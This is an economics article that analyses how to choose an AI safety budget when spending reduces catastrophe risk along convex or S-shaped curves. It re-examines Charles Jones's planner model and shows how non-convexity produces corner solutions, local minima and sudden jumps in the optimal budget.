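# S-shaped returns to AI safety spending and all-or-nothing optimal budgets

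## How economic models choose a safety budget

Advanced artificial intelligence may carry some risk of a catastrophe that kills most people or everyone. Governments and companies can pay to lower that risk by funding research on controlling AI systems, by funding testing and security, or by forgoing income to build more slowly. To find the best budget, economists weigh the consumption people give up now against a better chance of being alive later. The answer depends on how much is at stake and on the shape of the curve that links spending to risk. If each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before, spending should rise until the next dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. This rule can fail if the curve is S-shaped, so that small budgets do almost nothing and larger ones reduce the risk a great deal. The best budget may then be either zero or a large sum.

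The clearest statement of the standard case is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount. His stronger argument uses the value of a statistical life, around $10 million, which US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, which is more than GDP per person (about $85,000). So even a small risk to everyone could justify large spending, provided the spending reduces the risk.

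### The planner's problem

Jones imagines one representative person who decides for society, which economists often call a planner. The planner has income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest. Time comes in periods of T years, with T equal to ten in his baseline. The catastrophe can strike only once, at the end of the first period, with probability δ(x). This is the hazard function: the probability of catastrophe over a stated period, as a function of safety spending. If people survive, they go on to a future worth V, which the planner multiplies by a discount factor β because it lies in the future. The planner chooses x to make the following as large as possible:

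u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here u is the utility, or satisfaction, that people get from consumption. As safety spending rises, the first term falls and the second grows. The baseline gives no weight to future generations, so V covers only the remaining lifetime of people now alive.

Suppose the planner raises x by a tiny amount. The loss is that amount times u′(y − x), the utility of the last bit of consumption. The gain is the fall in hazard, −δ′(x), times the discounted value of the future. As long as the gain is larger, more spending helps, and once the loss is larger, less would be better. At a best budget strictly between nothing and everything the two must therefore be equal:

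u′(y − x) = −δ′(x)βV

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York puts the first-order condition in dollars. If a life is worth $10 million, the last dollar spent per person should cut the probability of death by about one in ten million.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a best budget between the limits. It holds wherever the slope of the planner's objective is zero, which includes local minima as well as local maxima. Whether the objective has any local minima between the limits depends on δ(x).

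Jones's planner also decides only once. In other models, safety builds up over time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), for example, describes a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers.

### A curve with diminishing returns

For the hazard function Jones assumes an exponential decline:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

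With no spending, the hazard is δ₀. With unlimited spending, the last term vanishes and the hazard falls to (1 − φ)δ₀, so φ is the fraction of the risk that spending can remove, and φδ₀ is the reducible hazard. N is the number of people who each spend x, and Jones sets it to 1. The parameter α governs how quickly spending reduces the hazard, but nobody has data to estimate it. Jones therefore asks what fraction ξ of the reducible hazard would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety, and his baseline guess is half. With T at ten years, the formula αN = −T ln(1 − ξ) converts this guess into an exponent αN of about 6.9.

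| Quantity | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Probability of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| φ | Fraction of that probability that spending can remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| ξ | Fraction of the reducible hazard that one year's GDP removes | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of life | Remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| T | Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

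In the baseline, spending one year's worth of GDP lowers the hazard from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. A second year's worth lowers it to 0.625 percent and a third to about 0.56 percent, approaching a floor of 0.5 percent. Each step removes half as much hazard as the one before. A hazard function is convex when each further unit of spending removes less hazard than the last, and economists here call this diminishing returns.

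Convexity is what makes the first-order condition safe to use. With the exponential curve the condition becomes

e^(αNx) = αNφδ₀βV / u′(y − x)

The left side rises with x, while the right side falls because each further cut in consumption hurts more when people consume less, which raises u′. The two curves therefore cross at most once. Jones makes this argument and concludes that there is "typically a unique solution".

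The same point holds for convex curves in general. The second derivative of the planner's objective is u″(y − x) − δ″(x)βV. The first term is negative because extra consumption adds less utility as consumption rises. With a convex hazard function, δ″ is positive, so the second term also lowers the second derivative. The objective is then concave, and any spending level where its slope is zero is the optimum. A logistic curve starts nearly flat and then steepens, so δ″ is negative over its early stretch and the second term raises the second derivative there.

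### When the best budget is zero

The word "typically" leaves room for one exception. The two sides of the condition may fail to cross at any positive level of spending, and then the planner does best by spending nothing. Economists call this a corner solution: a best budget at the edge of what is allowed, such as zero or the whole available budget. (The other corner never arises in Jones's model. He gives people a utility function in which the last scrap of consumption becomes infinitely valuable, so the planner would not spend it all.)

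Jones's rule for the zero corner compares cost and benefit at the very first dollar. The planner should spend nothing if

u′(y) > −δ′(0)βV

With the exponential curve, and after some rounding, this becomes ξT × WTP < 1, where WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of removing the whole reducible hazard, as a multiple of GDP. Jones computes WTP for a 40-year-old with forty years left and a life valued at $10 million. Ten years later, the remaining life is worth $7.5 million, which after discounting is roughly 120 times a year's consumption. Multiplying by a reducible hazard of half a percentage point gives a WTP of 0.6. The left side of the test is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so the planner should spend something. If either φ or ξ were five times smaller, the left side would fall to 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

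If the hazard curve is convex and the first dollar of safety spending isn't worth spending, then no safety budget is worthwhile. The first dollar removes more hazard than any later one, and it reduces utility the least because consumption is still at its highest. Every later dollar is therefore an even worse use of money, and adding more of them can't make the total worthwhile. This is why the marginal test, which allows more spending only if the next small amount is worthwhile, agrees with the total test, which compares the whole benefit of a budget with its whole cost. The argument depends on the first dollar being the best one, so it fails for an S-shaped curve, where later dollars can remove more hazard than the first.

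Convexity also rules out jumps in the best budget. If the risk grows gradually, the best budget stays at zero until the left side of the test passes 1, then rises gradually.

### Jones's results

At the baseline values, the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which removes two-thirds of the reducible hazard and leaves a total risk of 0.67 percent. Halving the initial risk to 0.5 percent lowers the best budget to 8.3 percent of GDP, and doubling the risk to 2 percent raises it to 23.2 percent. The best budget falls if spending is either less or more effective than in the baseline. It is 7.2 percent if a year's GDP removes only 20 percent of the reducible hazard, and 12.5 percent if it removes 80 percent, because more effective spending removes most of the hazard sooner. Counting one future generation the size of the present one, with lives worth twice as much, raises the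 best budget to 29.5 percent.

Since nobody knows the true parameters, Jones also solved the model 10 million times, drawing each quantity in the table uniformly at random from its range. The best budget averages 8.1 percent of GDP across these runs. It is zero in 33.1 percent of them and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent. If the range for initial risk extends to 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with a best budget of zero falls to 12.8 percent.

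The January 2025 draft, the March 2025 version and the slides Jones presented in August 2025 contain the same simulation results. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, repeats the mean of slightly more than 8 percent and the finding that one-third of runs give zero, and puts the low end of Jones's recommendation at more than $310 billion a year.

By subtraction, the budget falls between zero and 1 percent of GDP in fewer than 2 percent of the runs. So a diminishing-returns model can already produce results that look close to all-or-nothing, even though its budget never jumps. Jones remarks that spending responds very steeply to the key parameters, and a steep rise from zero leaves few runs in the low range.

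### Do the units agree?

The recommended budget would cost roughly four times what the safety it buys is worth. In the baseline, willingness to pay for removing the whole reducible hazard is a single sum of 0.6 of one year's GDP. The budget removes two-thirds of that hazard, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP, but it costs 15.8 percent of GDP in each of ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total.

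The units do not match, and the mismatch seems to come from the calibration. To calculate α, Jones sets a year's GDP equal to 1/T of a period's income, so one unit of income in the model is ten years of GDP. But he enters the value of life as 180 (about 120 after the adjustments), measured in single years of consumption. In matching units, that 120 should be 12. The left side of the test at zero must also be divided by ten. Without Jones's rounding, it is 4.2 with the published units and 0.42 after the division. Because 0.42 is below 1, the best budget on the paper's own baseline assumptions would be zero.

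The August slides allow a check that doesn't depend on the model's units. In them, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, less than the roughly $85,000 per person that a year's GDP comes to. Because returns diminish, the first dollars reduce risk more than the average dollar does, but even at their rate, spending a year's GDP would buy a reduction worth only about $35,000 per person.

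The figure also fails if it is read as a single payment. Lashkari writes the baseline as 0.16 × $86,000, which is a share of one year's income. By Jones's own calibration of effectiveness, a payment of that size would remove only about a tenth of the reducible hazard, not the two-thirds in his results table. It would cost 0.16 years of GDP and buy safety worth about 0.06 years of GDP.

The paper's derivation, its convexity argument and the form of its zero-spending rule still hold. Its budgets are also correct, but for larger risks. Dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect in the equations as dividing the risk by ten, so with T at ten years, the 15.8 percent budget is right for an initial risk of 10 percent and the 8.3 percent budget for an initial risk of 5 percent. Those risks are in line with a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of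 existential risk was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question, though he does not say over how many years.

The claim that a risk of about 1 percent is enough to justify spending no longer holds under these assumptions about effectiveness. In a rough recalculation of the simulations over the same ranges, with the units matched, the budget is zero in about 85 percent of runs instead of 33.1 percent.

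### The stake, in percent of GDP a year

The simplest way to avoid this problem is to state every cost and benefit as a yearly flow, as Jones does in his introduction. He takes the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1 percent risk, spreads it over the ten or twenty years before the risk arrives, and gets 5 to 10 percent of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

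The stake, G, is the most society would pay each year, in percent of GDP, to remove the whole reducible hazard. Jones's baseline willingness to pay is 0.6 years of GDP, which gives G = 6 when spread over ten years. G = 10 is the top of his introductory range and a convenient round number for a worked example.

The stake in Jones's calculation could well be too high or too low. Valuing future generations would raise it. Actual spending suggests a lower figure, if public budgets are any guide to what people want. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier looks at what the United States has spent on defense against asteroids, another danger that could kill everyone and that no country can remove only for itself. She roughly estimates that this spending implies a value of around $0.75 million per American life, against $7.5 million in Jones's calculation, which would make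 the stake a tenth as large. She suggests that people may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or that they may care a great deal but find small probabilities hard to judge.

In the example, x is safety spending in percent of GDP a year, and L(x) is the fraction of the hazard that remains at that level of spending, for the part that money can remove. The net benefit of a budget is

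N(x) = G(L(0) − L(x)) − x

with N now standing for net benefit and no longer for population. The bracket is the fraction of hazard that the spending takes away, G turns it into percent of GDP a year, and the final term is the cost. One simplification is worth flagging. Each point of GDP costs exactly one point here, while in Jones's model the sacrifice grows heavier as consumption shrinks (at a budget of 10 percent, by a bit under a quarter). This keeps the arithmetic short and puts all the curvature into L(x), whose shape is the matter in dispute.

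With Jones's exponential curve and his baseline effectiveness, spending the first 1 percent of GDP a year would remove just under 7 percent of the reducible hazard. At G = 10, that reduction is worth about 0.7 percent of GDP, less than the 1 percent it costs. Because the curve is convex, no larger budget can do better.

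## Why a logistic hazard curve gives two solutions

With an S-shaped curve and the same stake of 10 percent of GDP a year, a budget of about 5.4 percent of GDP is worth far more than it costs, even though the first dollar buys much less safety than on Jones's exponential curve. The first-order condition now holds at two budgets: the best one available and the worst one below about 12 percent of GDP.

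### The curve and its slope

A logistic hazard curve is nearly flat at low spending, falls steeply around a midpoint and then flattens again. The fraction of hazard that remains is

L(x) = 1/(1 + e^(k(x − m)))

The midpoint m is the spending level at which half the hazard remains, and k sets how steeply the hazard falls. The remaining fraction drops from 88 percent to 12 percent over a range of spending 4/k wide, centered on m. In the example, k = 2 and m = 4, so most of the fall happens between 3 and 5 percent of GDP, around a threshold of 4 percent.

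To find the slope, write E for e^(k(x − m)), so that L = 1/(1 + E). Differentiating gives −kE/(1 + E)². Since E/(1 + E) equals 1 − L, this simplifies to

L′(x) = −kL(1 − L)

The product L(1 − L) is close to zero when almost all or almost none of the hazard remains, and it peaks at one quarter when L is one half. At this midpoint, the hazard falls at a rate of k/4. In the example, that is half the reducible hazard per percent of GDP, about 750 times the rate at zero spending.

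Differentiating once more gives the curvature:

L″(x) = k²L(1 − L)(1 − 2L)

Every factor in this expression is positive except the last, which changes sign at x = m, where L is one half. Below m the curvature is negative, so the curve gets steeper and each unit of spending removes more hazard than the one before. Economists call this a non-convexity. Above m the curvature is positive and the usual diminishing returns apply.

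The fraction of hazard removed, L(0) − L(x), is therefore an S-shaped function of spending. Udell and Boyd (2018), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, call a continuous function sigmoidal if it is convex up to some point and concave after it. (Their definition also covers functions that are convex throughout or concave throughout.)

### The first-order condition becomes a quadratic

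The slope of the net benefit, N(x) = G(L(0) − L(x)) − x, is the marginal benefit, −GL′(x), minus the marginal cost, which is 1. Setting the two equal and substituting the formula for L′ gives

GkL(1 − L) = 1, or L(1 − L) = 1/(Gk)

This is a quadratic equation in L, with roots

L = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4/(Gk)))

If Gk is less than 4, there is no solution. Marginal benefit peaks at Gk/4, which is then less than 1, so even the most productive dollar returns less than a dollar and the best budget is zero. If Gk equals 4, the two solutions merge at the midpoint, where the slope of N touches zero without changing sign. If Gk is greater than 4, there are two solutions.

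Marginal benefit only falls on Jones's curve, but on the logistic curve it starts near zero, rises to a peak at m, and then falls. Any cost line below that peak crosses the marginal benefit curve twice, once where it is rising and once where it is falling.

In the example Gk is 20, so L(1 − L) must equal 0.05. The roots are L = 0.947 and L = 0.053. To turn them into budgets, solve the definition of L for x:

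x = m + (1/k) ln((1 − L)/L)

The solutions are x = 2.56 and x = 5.44, the same distance below and above the midpoint. Both satisfy the condition that the next dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety.

### One minimum and two maxima

The second derivative of N distinguishes the two solutions. In general it is −GL″(x), but at a solution GkL(1 − L) equals 1, which reduces it to

N″ = k(2L − 1)

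At x = 2.56, L is close to 1 and N″ is +1.79, so net benefit curves upward and this budget is a local minimum. Spending slightly more or slightly less would be better. At x = 5.44, N″ is −1.79, so this budget is a local optimum. It is better than all nearby budgets but may be worse than a distant one.

Zero spending is also a local optimum in the example. The first-order condition doesn't hold there, but spending cannot go below zero, so we only need to check whether a small increase would help. It wouldn't, because the first dollar buys less than a cent's worth of safety. Zero remains a local optimum for any stake below 1/(kL(0)(1 − L(0))), which is about 1,490 percent of GDP a year.

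| Spending x (% of GDP a year) | Hazard remaining, L(x) | Marginal benefit | Net benefit, N(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9997 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.05 | −0.98 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.35 | −1.82 |
| 2.56 | 0.947 | 1 | −2.03 |
| 3 | 0.881 | 2.10 | −1.81 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 5.00 | +1.00 |
| 5 | 0.119 | 2.10 | +3.80 |
| 5.44 | 0.053 | 1 | +4.03 |
| 6 | 0.018 | 0.35 | +3.82 |
| 7 | 0.002 | 0.05 | +2.97 |

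At 2.56 percent of GDP, spending is more than halfway to the threshold but has removed only about 5 percent of the hazard. Between 2.56 and 5.44 percent, marginal benefit exceeds marginal cost, and the gains more than offset the losses from the first 2.56 percent. The best budget is therefore 5.44 percent, which yields a net benefit of 4.03 percent of GDP a year, compared with zero for spending nothing.

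The second-order condition shows that 5.44 is a local maximum, but not that it is better than a budget of zero. If the stake were 3 instead of 10, the solutions would be 3.34 and 4.66. The upper one would still be a local maximum, but society would lose 2.29 percent of GDP a year by choosing it over zero. At some stake between 3 and 10, the upper solution becomes better than zero and the best budget jumps from zero to that solution, as the next section explains.

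An S-shaped curve does not always produce two competing optima. If the threshold is close to zero, or the curve is gentle, the first dollar may return more than it costs. With k = 1, m = 2 and the same stake, the marginal benefit at zero is 1.05. The lower solution is then a slightly negative budget, which is impossible. Net benefit rises from zero spending to a single peak near 4.06, so a planner following the marginal test would find it.

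The same pattern appears in wildlife management. Law, in *Modelling Sex Ratio and Numbers for Translocation in Meta-Population Management*, works out how to divide a fixed budget among animals of an endangered species that managers move between habitats, when each animal's breeding success is an S-shaped function of the money spent on it. If every animal's share is below the inflection point, a division that satisfies the first-order conditions is a local minimum. Equal shares above that point give a local maximum, which may not be the best division. In Law's problem, spending more on one animal means spending less on another, whereas here spending more on safety means consuming less.

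### What convexity assumptions rule out

Most economic models of security spending rule out this problem by assumption. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's 2002 model, a standard one for cybersecurity, has almost the same structure as the example. A firm chooses a security budget to maximize the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) lists the model's assumptions, including that the probability of a breach is a decreasing, convex function of spending. The first-order condition then gives the best budget. For the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb examined, that budget never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 percent. In the logistic example, the stake corresponds to the expected loss, and the best budget is 54 percent of it.

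Recent models of AI security rely on the same property. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm decides how much to spend on defending its deployed AI systems. The slope of its profit at zero defense is λθ − 1, where λθ combines the AI's capability with the size of the losses from a breach. Because profit is strictly concave in defense spending, this slope determines whether the firm spends anything. If λθ is at most 1, the firm spends nothing, and otherwise it spends √(λθ) − 1 for each unit of AI deployed. The budget grows smoothly from zero as λθ passes 1. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), which models a defender facing an attacker, likewise uses convexity to show that its marginal conditions are necessary and sufficient.

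These proofs are sound given the assumption. But on the logistic curve, the slope at zero is −0.993, close to its lowest possible value, and a planner who stopped at zero would miss a net gain of 4 percent of GDP a year.

### What a numerical solver finds

Modelers usually look for optima by computer, and many solvers work by climbing. The user supplies a starting budget, and the program computes the slope of net benefit there, moves slightly uphill, and repeats until no small move increases net benefit. According to *Local Optima vs. Global Optima*, a help page for LINDO's optimization software, all gradient-based nonlinear solvers converge to a point that is better than its immediate neighbors. Better points may exist farther away.

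In the example, a solver that takes small steps ends at zero from any starting budget below the local minimum at 2.56, and at 5.44 from any starting budget above it. If current spending is close to zero, an analyst who starts the solver there will get an answer of zero, and the solver will report that it has converged.

A solver can do worse if it uses only the first-order condition to find a budget. Newton's method approximates the slope of N by a straight line, moves to where that line reaches zero, and repeats. It can converge to any kind of flat point, including a minimum.

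| Starting budget | Small uphill steps lead to | Newton's method leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No solution (jumps to 10.7, then far below zero) |
| 2 | 0 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 5.44 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 5.44 | 5.44 |
| 6 | 5.44 | 5.44 |
| 7 | 5.44 | No solution (jumps to −2.7, then far above the range) |

Newton's method, started at 3 percent of GDP, moves to 2.66 percent and then to 2.56 percent. The slope at 3 percent is positive, so more spending would help, but the method moves toward less spending. Checking the second-order condition would reveal the error.

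A common remedy is to run the search from many starting points. Artelys's documentation for its Knitro solver describes a procedure that picks random starting points, finds a local optimum from each and returns the best one. Artelys doesn't guarantee that this is the global optimum, but more starting points make it more likely. If the starting points in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 10 percent of GDP, one uphill search has a 26 percent chance of ending at zero, and five independent searches have about a 0.1 percent chance of all ending there.

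None of this is necessary when there is only one budget to choose, since anyone can compute N on a fine grid or compare its value at zero with its value at 5.44. The difficulty arises in larger models, where a path of spending over many years may have dozens of variables and nobody can plot the objective. Moles, Banga and Keller (2004), in *Solving nonconvex climate control problems*, tested several algorithms on an economic growth model in which cutting emissions can avoid or delay abrupt, irreversible climate damage. The two best results came from differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and recombines them, and a related evolution strategy. Some simpler random-search methods approached the best solution faster but converged to the wrong point. Pighin (2022), in *Nonuniqueness of minimizers for semilinear optimal control problems*, proves that another class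 of control problems can have local minima that are not global, and notes that gradient-type algorithms may get trapped in them.

Dividing money among several projects with S-shaped returns is harder still. Udell and Boyd point out that problems of this general kind are hard even to approximate. They also prove a bound for a funder who divides one budget among many projects, each with its own value and its own curve linking money to the probability of success. A simplified, convex version of the problem leads to a division whose expected value falls short of the best possible by at most the value of one project, however many projects there are. That error is small for a funder with a hundred comparable projects, but the bound is no help to a planner with a single project, because it allows an error as large as the whole stake.

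### When consumption has diminishing value

The example leaves out the growing sacrifice in Jones's model, which adds some curvature of its own. With it, the second-order condition for a local maximum is

u″(y − x) − δ″(x)βV < 0

Below the midpoint of a logistic curve, the utility term is negative and the hazard term is positive, so concave utility removes the local minimum only if its curvature outweighs the hazard's.

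In the example it comes nowhere near. Jones uses a utility function in which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls with the square of consumption. If income is 100 and the first unit of spending costs 1, a budget of x then costs 100x/(100 − x) instead of x. The first-order condition becomes

GkL(1 − L) = (100/(100 − x))²

The right side is the marginal cost, which rises slowly from 1 at zero spending to about 1.12 at 5.4 percent of GDP. The marginal benefit rises from 0.007 to 5 and then falls again, so the two still cross twice, at 2.59 and 5.38 percent of GDP. Net benefit is −2.10 at the lower solution and +3.72 at the upper one, both slightly lower than before.

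At the lower solution, the hazard term contributes +1.87 to the second derivative and the utility term contributes −0.02. A larger stake increases the hazard term in proportion, and a steeper curve can increase it further. Neither changes the utility function.

Concave utility can matter more when the threshold is a large share of income. If m were 60 percent of GDP, the marginal cost near the threshold would be about 6, higher than the peak marginal benefit of 5, so both solutions would disappear and only zero would remain. With a constant marginal cost, the solutions would still exist, at 58.56 and 61.44 percent of GDP, but it would not make sense to spend 61 percent of GDP to remove a hazard worth 10 percent.

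### A step function

As k grows, the hazard falls over a narrower range of budgets, and the two solutions move closer to the threshold of 4 percent of GDP. At k = 20 they are 3.74 and 4.26 percent. In the limit the curve becomes a step, and the hazard stays at its full level until the budget reaches 4 percent, where it drops to zero.

With a step, marginal benefit is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so the first-order condition has no solution at any stake. The best budget must be either zero or 4, because spending between them has no benefit and spending above 4 adds none. Spending 4 yields a net benefit of G − 4, or 6 percent of GDP a year in the example, compared with zero for spending nothing.

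When returns come in steps, researchers therefore choose among whole packages instead of using the derivative. In Law's version, spending on an animal yields no return until it reaches a minimum, after which the return is fixed, so the best plan is to move as many animals as the budget can fully pay for. Udell and Boyd describe a network in which each data flow is worth 1 if it gets at least one unit of capacity and 0 otherwise, so the operator must choose which flows to admit.

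Climate economists have treated a physical threshold in a similar way. In *Preserving the Ocean Circulation* (1999), Keller, Tan and colleagues studied the possible collapse of the Atlantic current that warms north-western Europe. They took William Nordhaus's DICE, a standard growth model of climate policy, and added a ceiling on greenhouse gases beyond which the current would collapse. Under their main assumptions, the ceiling was equivalent to 776 parts per million of carbon dioxide at the model's present rate of increase. They found the best path that stayed below the ceiling and compared the extra cost of doing so with the damage from a collapse. Damage of less than 1 percent of gross world product would justify a considerable cut in emissions.

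A planner can still use marginal conditions to find the cheapest way to stay under such a ceiling, but must compare total costs with total benefits to decide whether to stay under it at all.

### A curve that starts exactly flat

Another smooth S-shaped curve is logistic in the logarithm of spending:

L(x) = 1/(1 + (x/m)^n), with n greater than 1

Half the hazard still remains at x = m, and the curve's slope is −(n/x)L(1 − L) for positive x. Setting n = km, which is 8 in the example, makes this curve as steep at the midpoint as the logistic curve. The solutions at G = 10 are then 2.63 and 5.49, with net benefits of −2.29 and +3.77, much the same as before.

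The logistic and log-logistic curves have different slopes at zero spending. The logistic slope is tiny but not zero, so a large enough stake would make the first dollar worth spending. The log-logistic slope near zero is approximately −(n/m)(x/m)^(n−1). If n is greater than 1, this falls to zero as x does. Multiplying zero by any finite stake still gives zero, so the first small amount never repays its cost and zero spending is always a local optimum. With n = 1, the curve would be convex with a slope of −1/m at zero, and the first dollar would be worth spending whenever G exceeded m.

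This difference has no practical effect in the example, because the stake would have to be fifteen times GDP for the first dollar to be worth spending on the logistic curve. But it does affect the general claim that a high enough stake always makes the first dollar worth spending. That claim is true for the logistic curve but false for the log-logistic curve, where a high enough stake still justifies a large budget.

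## When the best budget jumps from zero to a large amount

In the example, the best budget jumps from zero to about 5 percent of GDP, the upper solution of the first-order condition, at some stake between 3 and 10. The total test can locate the jump by comparing the net benefits of these two local optima. The slope of net benefit can't, because it is zero at the upper solution whether the stake is 3 or 10.

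Zero spending has a net benefit of zero, so the upper solution wins whenever G(L(0) − L(x)) is greater than x. Dividing by the fraction of hazard removed gives

G > x / (L(0) − L(x))

The stake has to exceed the average cost on the right side, which is the budget divided by the fraction of hazard that the budget removes.

| Spending x (% of GDP a year) | Hazard removed | Average cost, x / (L(0) − L(x)) |
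|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 468 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 113 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 25.2 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 8.01 |
| 5 | 88.0% | 5.68 |
| 5.11 | 90.2% | 5.67 |
| 6 | 98.2% | 6.11 |
| 7 | 99.7% | 7.02 |

Small budgets have a very high average cost because they cover only the flat part of the curve, before it steepens. The average falls to a minimum of 5.67 at a budget of 5.11 percent of GDP, then rises because little hazard is left to remove. The best budget is therefore zero if the stake is below 5.67, and more than 5.11 percent of GDP if the stake is above it. Similarly, a textbook firm with large setup costs produces nothing until the price covers its lowest average cost, then starts at a substantial volume.

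### The line from zero that touches the benefit curve

The same result can be seen on a graph of the fraction of hazard removed against spending. The curve starts at the origin, stays close to the horizontal axis, climbs steeply around 4 percent of GDP and levels off just below 1. The steepest straight line from the origin to any point on the curve touches it at 5.11 percent of GDP and has a slope of 0.176, or 1/5.67. Between the origin and that point, the curve lies below the line.

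Whatever the stake G, the best budget is never strictly between zero and the point of contact. Let s be the slope of the line and x* the budget at the point of contact. Any budget x between zero and x* removes less than sx of the hazard, so its net benefit is less than (Gs − 1)x. If Gs is 1 or less, this bound is zero or negative, so spending nothing is better. If Gs is more than 1, the bound is less than (Gs − 1)x*, the net benefit at the point of contact, so spending x* is better.

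The straight line up to 5.11 and the benefit curve after it together form the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the benefit curve. Udell and Boyd construct the corresponding envelope from below, where the straight piece is at the other end, and find the point of contact by bisection. Bisection also works here. If the marginal benefit at a trial budget above the midpoint is higher than the average benefit up to that budget, the point of contact is at a larger budget.

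Udell and Boyd measure how far a function is from convex by its largest gap from its envelope. In the example, the largest gap comes at 2.89 percent of GDP, where the line has reached 51 percent of the hazard and the curve just under 10 percent. An analyst who knew only the two ends of the line and assumed steady progress between them would overstate the effect of that budget fivefold. (A planner can get closer to the line by alternating between zero and 5.11 over time, if safety spending carries over from one year to the next.)

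The argument depends on a constant cost per unit of spending. In Jones's model, each additional unit requires a larger sacrifice, but the planner can draw the line in the same way by measuring cost as the sacrifice instead of the money spent. The point of contact moves slightly, to 5.08 percent of GDP, and the stake at which the best budget jumps rises from 5.67 to 5.97.

### Three cut-offs for the stake

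| Stake G (% of GDP a year) | Upper solution | Net benefit there | Best budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.66 | −2.29 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.03 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 5.09 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 5.67 | 5.11 | 0 | 0 or 5.11 |
| 6 | 5.15 | +0.30 | 5.15 |
| 10 | 5.44 | +4.03 | 5.44 |
| 20 | 5.82 | +13.66 | 5.82 |

When the stake G is below 2, every additional dollar returns less than it costs, so net benefit falls as spending rises. Above 2, net benefit has a local maximum at a positive budget, but spending that amount is worse than spending nothing until G reaches 5.67. At G = 5, a government already spending 5 percent of GDP would find that small cuts and small increases both made things worse, and it could keep the program going indefinitely at a net loss of 0.6 percent of GDP a year.

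When the stake G reaches 5.67, the best budget jumps from zero to 5.11 percent of GDP. Raising G from 6 to 20 adds only about two-thirds of a percentage point, because the first 5 percent of GDP already removes nine-tenths of the hazard.

The third cut-off, at about G = 1,490, is the stake above which the first dollar pays for itself. At that stake the best budget is about 8 percent of GDP, and it is positive for all stakes above 5.67. So for stakes between 5.67 and 1,490, a planner who starts from zero and applies the marginal test spends nothing, although a large budget would be better.

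The range of stakes over which the marginal test goes wrong depends on how flat the curve is at the start. On the gentler curve with k = 1 and m = 2, where the test succeeded at a stake of 10, the best budget jumps at G = 4.90 and the first dollar pays for itself at G = 9.52. The test goes wrong only between these two stakes, which is a much narrower range.

### What moves the jump

In the example almost all the hazard is still there at zero spending, so L(0) is close to 1. The condition for the line to touch the curve, L(0) − L = kxL(1 − L), then simplifies to kxL = 1. Substituting the formula for L gives

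kx = 1 + e^(k(x − m))

The larger solution is the budget just after the jump. Dividing this budget by 1 − L gives the stake at which the jump happens. The table shows both values for several curves.

| Steepness k | Midpoint m | Stake at the jump | Budget just after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.88 | 5.54 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.67 | 5.11 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.98 | 4.72 |
| 20 | 4 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.44 | 2.77 |
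| 2 | 6 | 7.84 | 7.31 |
| 2 | 8 | 9.97 | 9.44 |

A steeper curve lowers both numbers toward the threshold, because the planner doesn't have to spend far past the midpoint to get most of the benefit. With a perfect step, both would be 4. Raising the threshold by one point of GDP increases the required stake by about 1.1 points.

The table implies that a planner whose stake is fixed at 10 should spend more on learning that the problem is harder than expected, but only up to a point. The best budget rises point for point with the midpoint until the effort is no longer worthwhile, then drops to zero. If the midpoint moves from 4 to 6 percent of GDP, the best budget rises from 5.44 to 7.44. It reaches 9.44 at a midpoint of 8 and is zero at 8.1.

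Jones's baseline stake, G = 6, is only 6 percent above the point where the best budget jumps from zero. If the reducible hazard were 0.47 percentage points instead of 0.5, a difference far smaller than our uncertainty about it, the best budget on this curve would be zero instead of 5.15 percent of GDP.

The best budget still jumps when the stake is uncertain. Net benefit is linear in the stake, G, so a planner who must set the budget before learning the true stake, and who cares only about the average outcome, should use the expected stake. Suppose the stake is either 10 or, as Chevalier's figures for asteroid defense would suggest, a tenth of that. At even odds, the expected stake is 5.5 and the best budget is zero. If the higher figure has a 52 percent chance of being right, the expected stake is 5.68 and the best budget is 5.11 percent of GDP, so two advisers who differ only slightly about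 the odds could recommend very different budgets.

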